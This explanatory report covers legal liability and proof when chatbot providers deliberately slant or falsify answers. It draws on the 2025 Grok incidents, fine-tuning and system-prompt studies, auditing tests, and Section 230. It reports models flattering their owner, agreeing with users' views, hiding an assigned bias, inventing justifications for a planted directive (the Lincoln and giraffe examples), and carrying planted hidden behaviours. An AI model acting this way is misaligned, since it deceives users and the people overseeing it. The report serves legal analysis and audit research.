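# Legal liability for ideological or false content that providers deliberately put into chatbot answers

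## How a provider puts content into a chatbot's answers

A company can make its chatbot state a falsehood, favour a political party or ignore unwelcome sources. The law on liability for such content is new and mostly unsettled. Lawyers apply rules from older disputes over newspapers, faulty goods, advertising, elections and websites that host other people's posts. Which rules fit depends partly on what the company did to the chatbot and whether it did so intentionally.

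Every company that offers a chatbot makes choices that steer its answers in some direction. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes the computing professor Jeremy Blackburn as saying that every model follows "some set of ideals or preferences". Deliberate insertion is the narrower practice of steering a chatbot in order to make it convey a particular claim or slant. A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces without anyone intending it.

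### Developer, provider and user

The model developer trains the large language model, the software that generates the text. The provider offers the chatbot to the public and controls its instructions. The user asks the question. Elon Musk's company xAI is both developer and provider of the chatbot Grok, but the two are often different firms. In August 2025 the company behind Donald Trump's social network Truth Social launched a search chatbot, Truth Search AI, built on technology from the AI search company Perplexity. According to Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025), a Perplexity spokesperson said that Truth Social is a customer that builds to its own specifications and that any limit on the chatbot's sources would come from Truth Social.

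Users also shape answers by how they ask and, where the chatbot remembers past conversations, by what they typed before. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Princeton-based Algorithms+Elections Project, reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states. Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, they put the same election questions to their own accounts with memory on and with memory off. With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale of slant. The effect is tiny, but it means that two people who ask the same question may get different text, unlike two buyers of the same newspaper.

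### Where a company can change an answer

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The developer then trains it further, on a smaller scale, to behave like an assistant. When a user types a question, the provider's software sends the model the question along with the provider's standing instructions and often search results. The model generates an answer from this input, and a filter may check the text before the user sees it. A company can intervene at each of these steps, but how much control it has differs greatly from step to step.

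Training data gives a developer the least control over answers. A developer can add or remove bodies of text but can hardly foresee which sentences will change, and much of the slant that comes from data is unintended. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* attributes the left-leaning answers of mainstream chatbots largely to text from Reddit and Wikipedia. Musk tried to push Grok the other way in June 2025, when he asked users of his social network, X, for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. Among the replies, Czopek found claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Michelle Obama is a man. xAI publishes little about its training data, according to *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* from the AI news site The Decoder, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of those replies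 were used. The record of such a choice consists of the dataset and any staff notes on how it was selected, and both normally stay inside the company.

Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training on examples of how the model should respond. In a common version, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of what they rated highly, so the choice of raters or the guidelines they follow can slant the answers. Gab, a far-right social network, advertises a chatbot named Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles". When the Brookings researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025, Arya scored at the most conservative end of both. It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined. The researchers asked Arya each question three times, and its answers were inconsistent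 on 42.5% of the questions.

In a Washington Post test in June 2026, by contrast, Arya produced a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The two tests are hard to compare because the quiz forced a choice between fixed options, while the Post looked at the arguments in the answers. Gab may also have changed the model between the tests. Still, a company that tries to build a conservative chatbot evidently may not succeed.

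The Chinese company DeepSeek has had more success in building a political line into the model itself. It lets anyone download its R1 model and run it privately. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that three comparison models treated as harmless but R1 censored. Only 2.7% of the results were refusals. In the rest, R1 skipped its usual visible reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, for instance that Taiwan has been Chinese territory since ancient times. The behaviour persisted when the researchers ran R1 themselves, where no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect it, so they infer that it comes from choices in training.

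Chinese law requires DeepSeek to restrict content, and companies in China apply such restrictions both in training and through filters (*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). A foreign provider that builds its chatbot on DeepSeek's R1 also adopts the model's political line, possibly without knowing it. Fine-tuning leaves a trail of example sets, rating guidelines and saved versions of the model, but outsiders can see hardly any of it, and the finished model contains no written instruction such as "praise the government".

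Most of the documented incidents involve the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider gives the model before each conversation and that users usually do not see. A provider can write these in plain language with a text editor, and doing so is just as easy if it did not train the model. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* contrasts this with a 2024 demonstration by the AI company Anthropic that required substantial research. Anthropic's researchers located the parts of their model Claude that represent the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them, after which Claude mentioned the bridge in love stories and in advice on how to spend ten dollars.

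A provider can choose the exact wording of a system prompt but has only loose control over its effect. In 2024 a reporter got Gab's chatbot Arya to list its instructions, which included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and "You are against vaccines" (Gilbert, *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*). Such a list is weak evidence on its own because a model can make it up, but Arya's answers were consistent with it. When WIRED tested the chatbot, it also answered that Donald Trump won the 2020 election. Of the methods, the system prompt is the most helpful for reconstructing events later, because it is readable text and a well-run company logs who changed it and when.

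Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the provider can restrict where they look. A list of permitted sites sets exactly which sources the chatbot can use, and it also records the provider's choice. Its effect on the answers is less predictable. Axios asked Truth Search and Perplexity's public website the same seven questions and found that their answers shared no sources. Fox News was the most common or the only source in every Truth Search reply, yet most of the replies resembled Perplexity's. Brookings similarly found that Truth Search cited a handful of conservative outlets, some barely relevant to the question, but still scored left of centre on both quizzes.

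Search may matter more when the question requires a choice. In October 2026 the research group Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, with web search on, whom to vote for in 479 US races. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) analyzed the published data in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. When the models named a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat about 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican about 92% of the time. With search off and the candidates listed in the question, Grok refused on all three attempts in 441 of the races, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo changed both the search setting and the question, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of search. The results are also not evidence that anyone at either company wanted its model to favor a party, since a lopsided result can come from training data or search results.

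Filters act on the answer after the model has written it, or sometimes on the question before the model receives it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 model on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. DeepSeek's servers rejected four topics with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and returned a blank for eight. For another 72, the model's visible reasoning dealt with the topic, but the final answer contained none of its key terms. DeepSeek's published description of the model leaves open whether a filter or the training caused this. A filter can target a topic or a word very precisely, but it is mainly useful for removing content. An error message reveals the filtering, but a smoothly evasive answer does not unless the model's reasoning is visible.

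### The Grok episodes of 2025

Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning. X users can tag Grok in a post, and it replies with a public post, so outsiders noticed these incidents within hours.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of misinformation saw, in the reasoning shown with its answer, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. According to Czopek, he blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and "thought it would help", and said that Musk had no part in it and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. xAI has therefore admitted to the instruction, but the claim that Musk was not involved rests on the company's word.

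In tests in April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The site inferred that xAI might be using other controls, such as further fine-tuning. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about such controls.

The second episode began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X. For several hours, Grok answered questions about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk had repeatedly promoted. xAI announced the next day that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy. Bloomberg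 Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". The company promised stricter checks and a 24-hour monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

xAI did not name the person or disclose how the change worked. The wording that circulated, an order to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", came from Grok's own output, and *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* cautions that Grok is not a reliable reporter on itself. In the same week Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder thought this might be an accidental side effect, since the reported instructions urged scepticism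 toward "mainstream narratives". That is a guess built on an unverified text, though a plausible one.

The cause of the July episode is less clear because the explanations conflict. In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the weekend of July 4, xAI added instructions to the public prompt for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, recommended Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline temporarily.

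A day later, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts much of the blame on users. When xAI apologized that weekend, it blamed itself. According to its statement in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*, an update to code "upstream" of the bot had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. xAI added that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". By the company's account, as reported by The Decoder, outdated instructions had accidentally been restored, including one about not shying away from political incorrectness. xAI thus admitted that its own instructions had produced the posts, but described the presence of those instructions as a mistake. No evidence has emerged that anyone there wanted praise of Hitler. But xAI did want politically incorrect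 answers, and it still asked for them in its revised prompt, provided that empirical evidence supported them.

To measure the prompts' effect, New York Times reporters then applied xAI's successive system prompts to Grok and asked it 41 political questions from a survey institute. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times' finding that by July 11 the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompts caused the slant. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* concludes that the slant of the public version was a deliberate editorial choice.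 However, the leftward shift in about a third of the answers, contrary to what Musk wanted, suggests that xAI controlled the result only loosely.

### Later cases

In July 2025, the new Grok 4 was also found to sometimes search for Musk's posts first when asked for its opinion on a contested subject. No one has found an instruction that told it to do this. xAI acknowledged the behavior in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. It said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, and so looked up what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI adjusted the prompt. It also wrote that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The public record does not contradict xAI's denial that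 it intended the behavior.

In November 2025 Grok began ranking Musk above LeBron James for fitness and above Albert Einstein for intelligence. Many of the posts were then deleted, apparently by xAI, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Musk said that users had manipulated the chatbot with "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trip it up. The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* objects that many of the questions were open-ended. That weakens Musk's explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone at xAI ordered the flattery.

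Companies sometimes advertise that they steer a chatbot's answers. Musk and X promoted the later version Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" chatbot, Fox News reported. Yet a Washington Post test in June 2026 found that Grok 4.3 gave one-sidedly left-leaning answers more often than one-sidedly right-leaning ones. On trans rights, however, Grok took only the right-leaning side, which is also Musk's, and The Decoder infers that someone intervened on that topic. That may be true, but a match between a chatbot's answer and its owner's opinion is circumstantial evidence, and xAI has made no admission comparable to those of February and May 2025.

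### Three legal roles and six test cases

Existing law could treat a chatbot provider as a publisher, a tool-maker or an intermediary. A publisher, such as a newspaper, counts as making a statement itself and has a speaker's rights and liability. A tool-maker is liable for defects in its product and for missing warnings, but not for statements as such. An intermediary, such as the host of a web forum, carries or stores other people's statements, and the law shields it from most liability for them.

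This report applies each body of law to the same six hypothetical cases. In the first five, the provider's management gives the instruction, and users do not see it.

1. The named critic: the provider instructs its chatbot to say that a particular critic of the company, whom it names, was convicted of fraud. No such conviction exists.
2. The false political claim: the chatbot is to state as fact something false about politics that names nobody. Arya's answer about the 2020 election comes close.
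3. The undisclosed preference: the chatbot is to speak better of one candidate than of the other, without stating a single false fact, while the provider advertises it as neutral.
4. The wrong voting date: the chatbot is to give some voters a false date for the election.
5. The source filter: the chatbot is to ignore sources critical of the provider's owner, as Grok's instructions had it in February 2025.
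6. The lone employee: one member of staff does any of these things against company policy, which is how xAI described the events of May 2025.

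## What makes an insertion deliberate, and how it is proved

An insertion is deliberate because of its purpose, and nobody can tell that purpose from the answer alone. A false claim that a critic was convicted of fraud looks the same whether a manager ordered it or the model hallucinated it.

### Four things that resemble deliberate insertion

Hallucination is the most familiar source of false chatbot answers. Developers' tests tend to reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty, so models learn to guess, as Timoneda explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). Usually nobody at the company has considered the subject of the answer. But a company might use the system prompt to instruct its chatbot to be scathing about the company's critics, and the model might respond by inventing a fraud conviction. Management would then have wanted the hostility but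 not chosen the accusation, whereas in the test case of the named critic, management dictated the accusation itself.

Slant can also be an unintended by-product of training. A company might find its chatbot too "woke", tune it on respectable conservative material and then discover that it makes false claims about race that nobody there wanted. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports an experiment close to this scenario. The researchers had an AI model answer 200 economics questions, each in a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced version. The answers were dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. The researchers checked that they were factually defensible, and all the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation screening. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each version and questioned the resulting models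 on subjects missing from the training, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste.

Another model scored the political lean of each answer from 0 to 1, and the shift is the tuned model's average score minus the original model's. Across the unrelated subjects, the right-leaning version shifted 0.186 to the right and the left-leaning version 0.168 to the left. Tuning on just 50 pieces of workplace advice, written in the style of an HR consultant who stresses structural causes, shifted the model 0.152 to the left.

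Some answers were extreme. When asked about the work of the political scientist Charles Murray, one right-leaning version attributed 70 to 80% of the gap between Black and White IQ scores to genetic differences, while the original model was dismissive of his work. On 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, the main right-leaning version had an average extremity score of 0.28, compared with 0.09 for the original. It also scored higher on prompts designed to draw out hard-left views (0.31 compared with 0.11), so part of the change may be a general increase in extremity rather than a shift to the right.

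The effect was much smaller in Google's open model Gemma 3. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the right-leaning version shifted significantly in only two of ten subject areas, though the left-leaning version still shifted in all ten.

A company in this position can truthfully deny that it chose the claims about race, but it will find it harder to say that it had no way to foresee them. When the researchers put five of the training examples into the prompt of the unmodified model, its answers usually shifted in the same direction as after fine-tuning, but less. Any developer can run this check before training at little expense. The check can miss some effects, because fine-tuning sometimes changed answers on subjects where the examples in the prompt had not.

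A provider may also learn of an innocent error and leave it in place. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong voting date, users report it, staff confirm it, and management postpones the repair until after the election. Nobody inserted the wrong date, but management decided to let voters keep seeing it. A manager who delays the repair because they like the effect on turnout is in a different position from a team that has a long list of faults or whose quick fix would break other answers, although outsiders see the same uncorrected answer in each case.

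Finally, companies blame users, as Musk did in July and November 2025. This is sometimes fair, as when a user asks for a speech full of falsehoods. The case is harder when the user only mentions an opinion. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, in which the users differed only in a randomly assigned identity. When the user was a climate sceptic, about a quarter of Grok 4.3's answers took the sceptic's side outright and described the warming as mostly natural. Its answers to users who revealed no opinion averaged 9.64 on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. Four of the other systems gave sceptics practically the same answer as everyone else.

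Yet all six systems followed the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. They all therefore have a tendency to agree with users, and Timoneda infers that developers decide where to suppress it. That doesn't make every falsehood that agrees with the user deliberate, but it weakens the excuse that the user was responsible.

### Intending the words, intending the slant, knowing the risk

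A provider may want a specific statement to appear, or only a general slant, such as more sympathy for one party. It may also want neither but know roughly what its choices will produce. Legal rules differ in which of these they require.

Fraud is among the hardest claims to prove because the claimant normally has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false and meant someone to rely on it. Laws against misleading voters about when to vote typically require something similar. Managers who order that a chatbot give a false election date have both the knowledge and the purpose. US public figures who sue for defamation have to prove somewhat less, because actual malice includes reckless disregard of the truth.

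Few rules depend on whether a provider intended the slant itself. US campaign-finance law comes closest, since it defines an expenditure partly by the purpose of influencing a federal election. Intent can even help a provider that claims free speech protection for its chatbot's viewpoint, because the claim is stronger if the provider chose that viewpoint.

American tort law treats a consequence as intended if the actor knew it was substantially certain to follow, even if the actor did not want it. The company with the "less woke" chatbot rarely knows that any particular falsehood is substantially certain to result, so its conduct looks more like recklessness or negligence. Negligence requires only that a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm and taken precautions.

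Some rules apply regardless of the defendant's state of mind. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a deceptive advertisement even if the advertiser believed it, and a manufacturer can owe damages for a defect it didn't know about. Under these rules, proof of deliberate steering mostly affects the size of the penalty and the credibility of the defence.

### Whose state of mind counts in a company

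A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it what certain people knew or wanted. This is easy when those people are directors or senior managers. In the first five test cases, management gives the instruction, so management's purpose counts as the company's.

Intent is harder to prove when knowledge is scattered among a company's staff. US law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their duties, but courts do not always let a claimant combine what different employees knew. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper's files held articles that contradicted an advertisement it had printed. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove the required state of mind, which had to exist in the people responsible for publishing the advertisement.

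A chatbot has no obvious counterpart to the editor who approves a page. The engineer who instructs the model to assume that the media are biased may never see the resulting falsehood, while the colleague who handles complaints sees it but may not know what caused it. If a court requires one person who knew of both the instruction and the falsehood, a company benefits from keeping those two employees from sharing information.

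A different problem arises when an employee inserts content alone. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even when it has forbidden them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, excludes from that scope an independent course of conduct in which the employee does not intend to serve the employer at all.

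Suppose an engineer makes the chatbot call a critic of the company a convicted fraudster, believing that this protects the company. If editing prompts is part of the engineer's job, the company will probably be liable, even if no manager knew. The engineer's knowledge that the claim was false also counts against the company. If the engineer instead targets a former landlord, the company has a good defence.

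The UK Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2020 in a case against the supermarket chain Morrisons. An auditor at Morrisons had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, since the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company. German tort law also lets employers avoid liability if they prove that they chose and supervised the employee with due care.

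xAI said the employee who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 was trying to help, which makes the act more like the first engineer's. xAI did not disclose who made the May 2025 change or why, so the public cannot tell which kind of act it was.

A company that is not liable for the employee's wrong may still be liable for its own carelessness. xAI's statement that someone circumvented its review process helps both sides in such a dispute, because it shows that xAI had a rule and that one person could get around it three months after a similar incident. If management finds the change and leaves it in place, the company can no longer present it as one employee's act. Punitive damages usually require more than misconduct by an ordinary employee. In California, for example, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the misconduct, authorized it, approved it afterwards,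 or knowingly kept on a dangerous employee.

### Prompts, logs and messages

The best evidence of purpose is a record written at the time. A system prompt can be enough by itself, since an instruction to ignore sources critical of the owner makes the aim explicit. The change log may also show who approved the instruction. Internal messages matter most when the instruction is vague or the steering took place in training, because they may show why a team preferred one set of examples to another.

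American claimants can demand a company's internal records in discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence. They usually reach discovery only if the judge first finds their complaint plausible, so the complaint has to rely on what outsiders can see. Claimants in most of Europe have weaker means of obtaining internal documents.

Some companies, including xAI and Anthropic, publish system prompts, which helps, but these do not show every change in what users receive. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to rate 40 actions of recent US presidents. On five days in September 2026, the ratings from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral. At its highest effort setting, it rated 14.3% of actions as having no material effect, against 2.5% on the other days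 before Anthropic released the next model. Anthropic's published prompt showed no change in that period, so someone relying on it would have missed the shift. Vasilyev does not know the cause, and nothing points to a political motive.

### Comparing answers over time

An auditor without access to the company's records can still check whether a chatbot's answers have changed. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test to do this using only the answers.

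1. The auditor picks a sensitive subject and prepares a few open questions about it. Kröger and Barkett had OpenAI's GPT-4o write five.
2. The auditor asks the chatbot each question several times and keeps the answers as a baseline.
3. Later, the auditor asks the same questions the same number of times.
4. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, converts every answer. The auditor averages the lists in each batch and calculates the cosine similarity *s* of the two averages. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.
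5. A chatbot varies its wording anyway, so the auditor needs to know how low *s* could fall by chance. For each question, a program shuffles the old and new answers together, deals them into two random batches and calculates the similarity again. It repeats this many times.
6. The *p*-value is the share of these random deals with a similarity of *s* or lower. If it is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

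Kröger and Barkett tried the test on system prompts they had changed themselves. In one trial they added a religious identity to a neutral prompt, and the test correctly distinguished changed from unchanged prompts in 95 to 98% of comparisons, depending on the model. In another, they gave the model a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention that belief. Accuracy was 98 to 100%, even though the questions covered politics in general and never the theory. The test was also right in all 50 comparisons between the long prompt that xAI published for Grok 4 and a version rewritten with a conservative Christian slant. They could not try the real prompt of May 2025 because xAI never released it.

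These are strong results for detecting a change, but they don't show why it was made. Even a typing error in the system prompt can set off the test, so a corrected typo and an order to favour a candidate could both produce a *p*-value below 0.05. The test also needs a baseline from before the change, so it misses a slant that was present at release. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to the system prompt, not fine-tuning or search restrictions. An auditor who ran the test daily at the 0.05 threshold should expect about 18 false alarms a year from a chatbot that never changed. An alarm does give a claimant a date to compare with the company's change log.

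Unexplained changes are common enough to make that comparison necessary. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tested 12 models for more than 100 days with over 12,000 questions. It found both abrupt and gradual changes, and Vasilyev notes that only some of the abrupt ones coincided with known model updates.

Showing the direction of a change takes a different kind of measurement. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two now outdated models to be liberal or conservative and used them as reference points. They then measured separately how often a model declined to answer and which way it leaned when it did answer. The unmodified models mostly avoided the questions.

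That separation matters because an average can hide a change. Timoneda compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July on abortion, using a scale from 0 (most anti-abortion) to 10 (the opposite). If refusals count as a neutral 5, the two versions have similar averages, 5.10 and 4.72. But Grok 3 adapted to users on both sides when it answered at all, while Grok 4.3 gave liberals roughly centrist answers and still agreed with conservatives. The change fits Musk's public statements, but Timoneda concludes that outsiders cannot observe whether xAI intended it or it was a side effect of other training decisions.

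### Hidden slant without a hidden order

Answers can also steer users covertly without anyone having written an instruction to do so. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions with no correct answer, on topics from student debt to wedding etiquette. They first made each model pick a side. Then, in new conversations, a user who leaned one way asked for help thinking the question through. The replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when it conflicted with the model's pick, and 16% when it matched. Of the critical replies, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view of its own.

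Common industry tests of even-handedness measure whether a model can argue either side when asked, and all six models could do so at nearly full strength. A provider can therefore cite a good score on such a test even if its chatbot gives slanted advice. On public policy, the models differed sharply. Grok 4.6 argued for its own side, GPT-5.6 Terra largely followed the user, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave no verdict in about 88% of its replies. Pradhan and colleagues attribute these differences to training, "deliberately or not". They used other AI models as judges and a single wording for each type of request, so the exact percentages may differ in ordinary conversations.

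The researchers also examined the internal activity of three models whose weights are public. One of them, Ministral 14B, followed users' political leanings almost perfectly. They could still predict from its activity, with 88% accuracy against a baseline of 53%, which side it had picked. A court's expert with similar access might find a lean that does not show in the answers, but would not learn from it who wanted the model to lean that way.

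A chatbot's bias in favour of its own developer looks more suspicious. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI, and rarely disclosed the bias. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Google is unlikely to have ordered that, so training can evidently produce a bias about the developer that nobody requested. The Claude result alone is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic ordered the bias.

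### What a chatbot reports about itself

Users who get a strange answer often ask the chatbot who told it to say that. The reply is most useful when it repeats the system prompt, because that text is part of the model's input. *Just Ask* (2026) checked prompts obtained from chatbots against independent sources, including the Grok prompt that xAI had published, and judged them genuine. An extracted prompt is more credible when repeated attempts agree, and a match with a log or a published copy confirms that it is genuine.

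A system prompt can also tell a chatbot to hide the bias it has been given. In an experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), the older model GPT-3.5-turbo answered political questions in the role of a Democrat or a Republican. With simple instructions, it mentioned the role in 18 to 89% of its written reasoning. When the researchers told it to hide the role, it never mentioned it, but its answers stayed biased.

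A model's explanations of a particular answer are even less reliable. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted a directive for DeepSeek's R1 to avoid Abraham Lincoln out of hatred for humans. The model left Lincoln out, then justified its selection with invented historical criteria. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 how many spots all living giraffes have, and added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate was 40 million or less. The model's summarized reasoning started at 54 million and went down in steps to 36 million, with repeated assurances that the estimate was honest.

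Models' statements about what training has done to them are even less reliable. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would give up a correct answer under pressure. The predictions barely correlated with the measured behaviour (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions about AI agents in general did just as well (0.28). Larger models were no better. A chatbot's statement that its developer trained it to harm someone is therefore very weak evidence. The activist Robby Starbuck cites such an "admission" in his defamation suit against Google.

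A model's confession does not necessarily deserve more trust than its denial. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models tend to describe themselves too favourably, which makes a confession more credible. But models tend to agree with whatever the user suggests, and people who ask about insertions usually suggest the answer.

Researchers are developing tools that make a model describe what it learned in fine-tuning. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested two such tools on models with seven planted behaviours, including slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes. By default the models did not report these behaviours. An existing tool uncovered some of them, but when it failed, it described a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. The researchers' own tool detected all seven and produced roughly half as many false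 reports. Using it requires the fine-tuned model and the data used to tune it, which a claimant will rarely have unless a court orders the company to hand them over.

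## Whose content is it? Immunity under Section 230

A person who sues a chatbot provider in the United States may never see the provider's prompts and change logs, because the provider can ask the judge to dismiss the case early under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law shields online services from most liability for what other people post on them. It covers a chatbot's answer only if the answer counts as someone else's content, and US courts have hardly begun to decide when it does.

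### What the statute protects

Before 1996, a service that removed some offensive posts could become liable for the ones it missed, which gave it a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded with subsection (c)(1), under which no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. If a man writes on Facebook that his neighbour is a thief, the neighbour can therefore sue him but not Meta, Facebook's owner, even if Meta knew the accusation was false.

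Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, among other areas. Services also remain liable for "the creation of content", as the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) confirms. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has issued many of the leading decisions on Section 230.

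In 2008 the Ninth Circuit considered how much help makes a website a co-creator of its users' content. Roommates.com, a site for people looking to share housing, required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. Housing groups sued it for discrimination. The court held that a website helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what allegedly makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by requiring the answers, so it had no immunity for that part of the profiles. It kept its immunity for an open box headed "Additional Comments", where some users wrote discriminatory remarks, because it had not told them what to write.

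Courts now call such a box a neutral tool, meaning a feature that people can use lawfully or unlawfully without the website pushing them toward unlawful use. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) gives another example from the Ninth Circuit, which in 2019 protected a site's automatic group recommendations and notifications.

A company that loses its immunity can still win the case. Roommates.com won four years after the first decision, when the Ninth Circuit ruled that the housing law did not apply to choosing a flatmate.

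### When the provider wrote the instruction

Suppose the named critic sues the provider over the invented fraud conviction. The argument that Section 230 does not protect the provider is as follows.

1. Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that someone else provided.
2. A company that is partly responsible for creating or developing a statement is itself a provider of that statement, whoever else contributed to it.
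3. A company that instructs its chatbot to make a statement is at least partly responsible for creating it.
4. What the company contributed is also what makes the statement unlawful.
5. Section 230 therefore does not protect the company from liability for the statement.

Hardly anyone disputes that Section 230 protects companies only for other people's information. A company that is partly responsible for the content loses this protection, because the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. Read literally, those words would remove almost all protection, since every website with a form or a layout helps to develop what its users post. Anyone arguing against immunity therefore also has to show that the company contributed the unlawful part.

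The provider could object that it did not create the statement because an employee wrote only an instruction and the model composed the sentence, but this objection is weak. A manager who dictates an accusation to a secretary is responsible for the letter, and the statute covers "development" as well as creation. The provider also cannot name another source, since the user asked an innocent question and no website contains the accusation.

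If another company trained the model, that company is in a better position to claim immunity, because it can point to the provider as the source of the accusation, much as Meta can point to the man who accused his neighbour. It loses some of that advantage if the model adds details the provider did not supply.

Whether the instruction contributed the unlawful part depends on its content. The false conviction and the wrong voting date are in the instruction itself, so the provider contributed them very directly. Harsh opinions are lawful, so if the instruction had asked only for hostility and the model had invented the conviction, the case would be close to an ordinary hallucination.

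The provider would probably have no immunity for the false political claim either, but it may not need any, because a falsehood that names nobody rarely gives anyone a right to sue. With the undisclosed preference, the answers contain no false fact, but the advertisement the company itself wrote calling the chatbot neutral could be unlawful.

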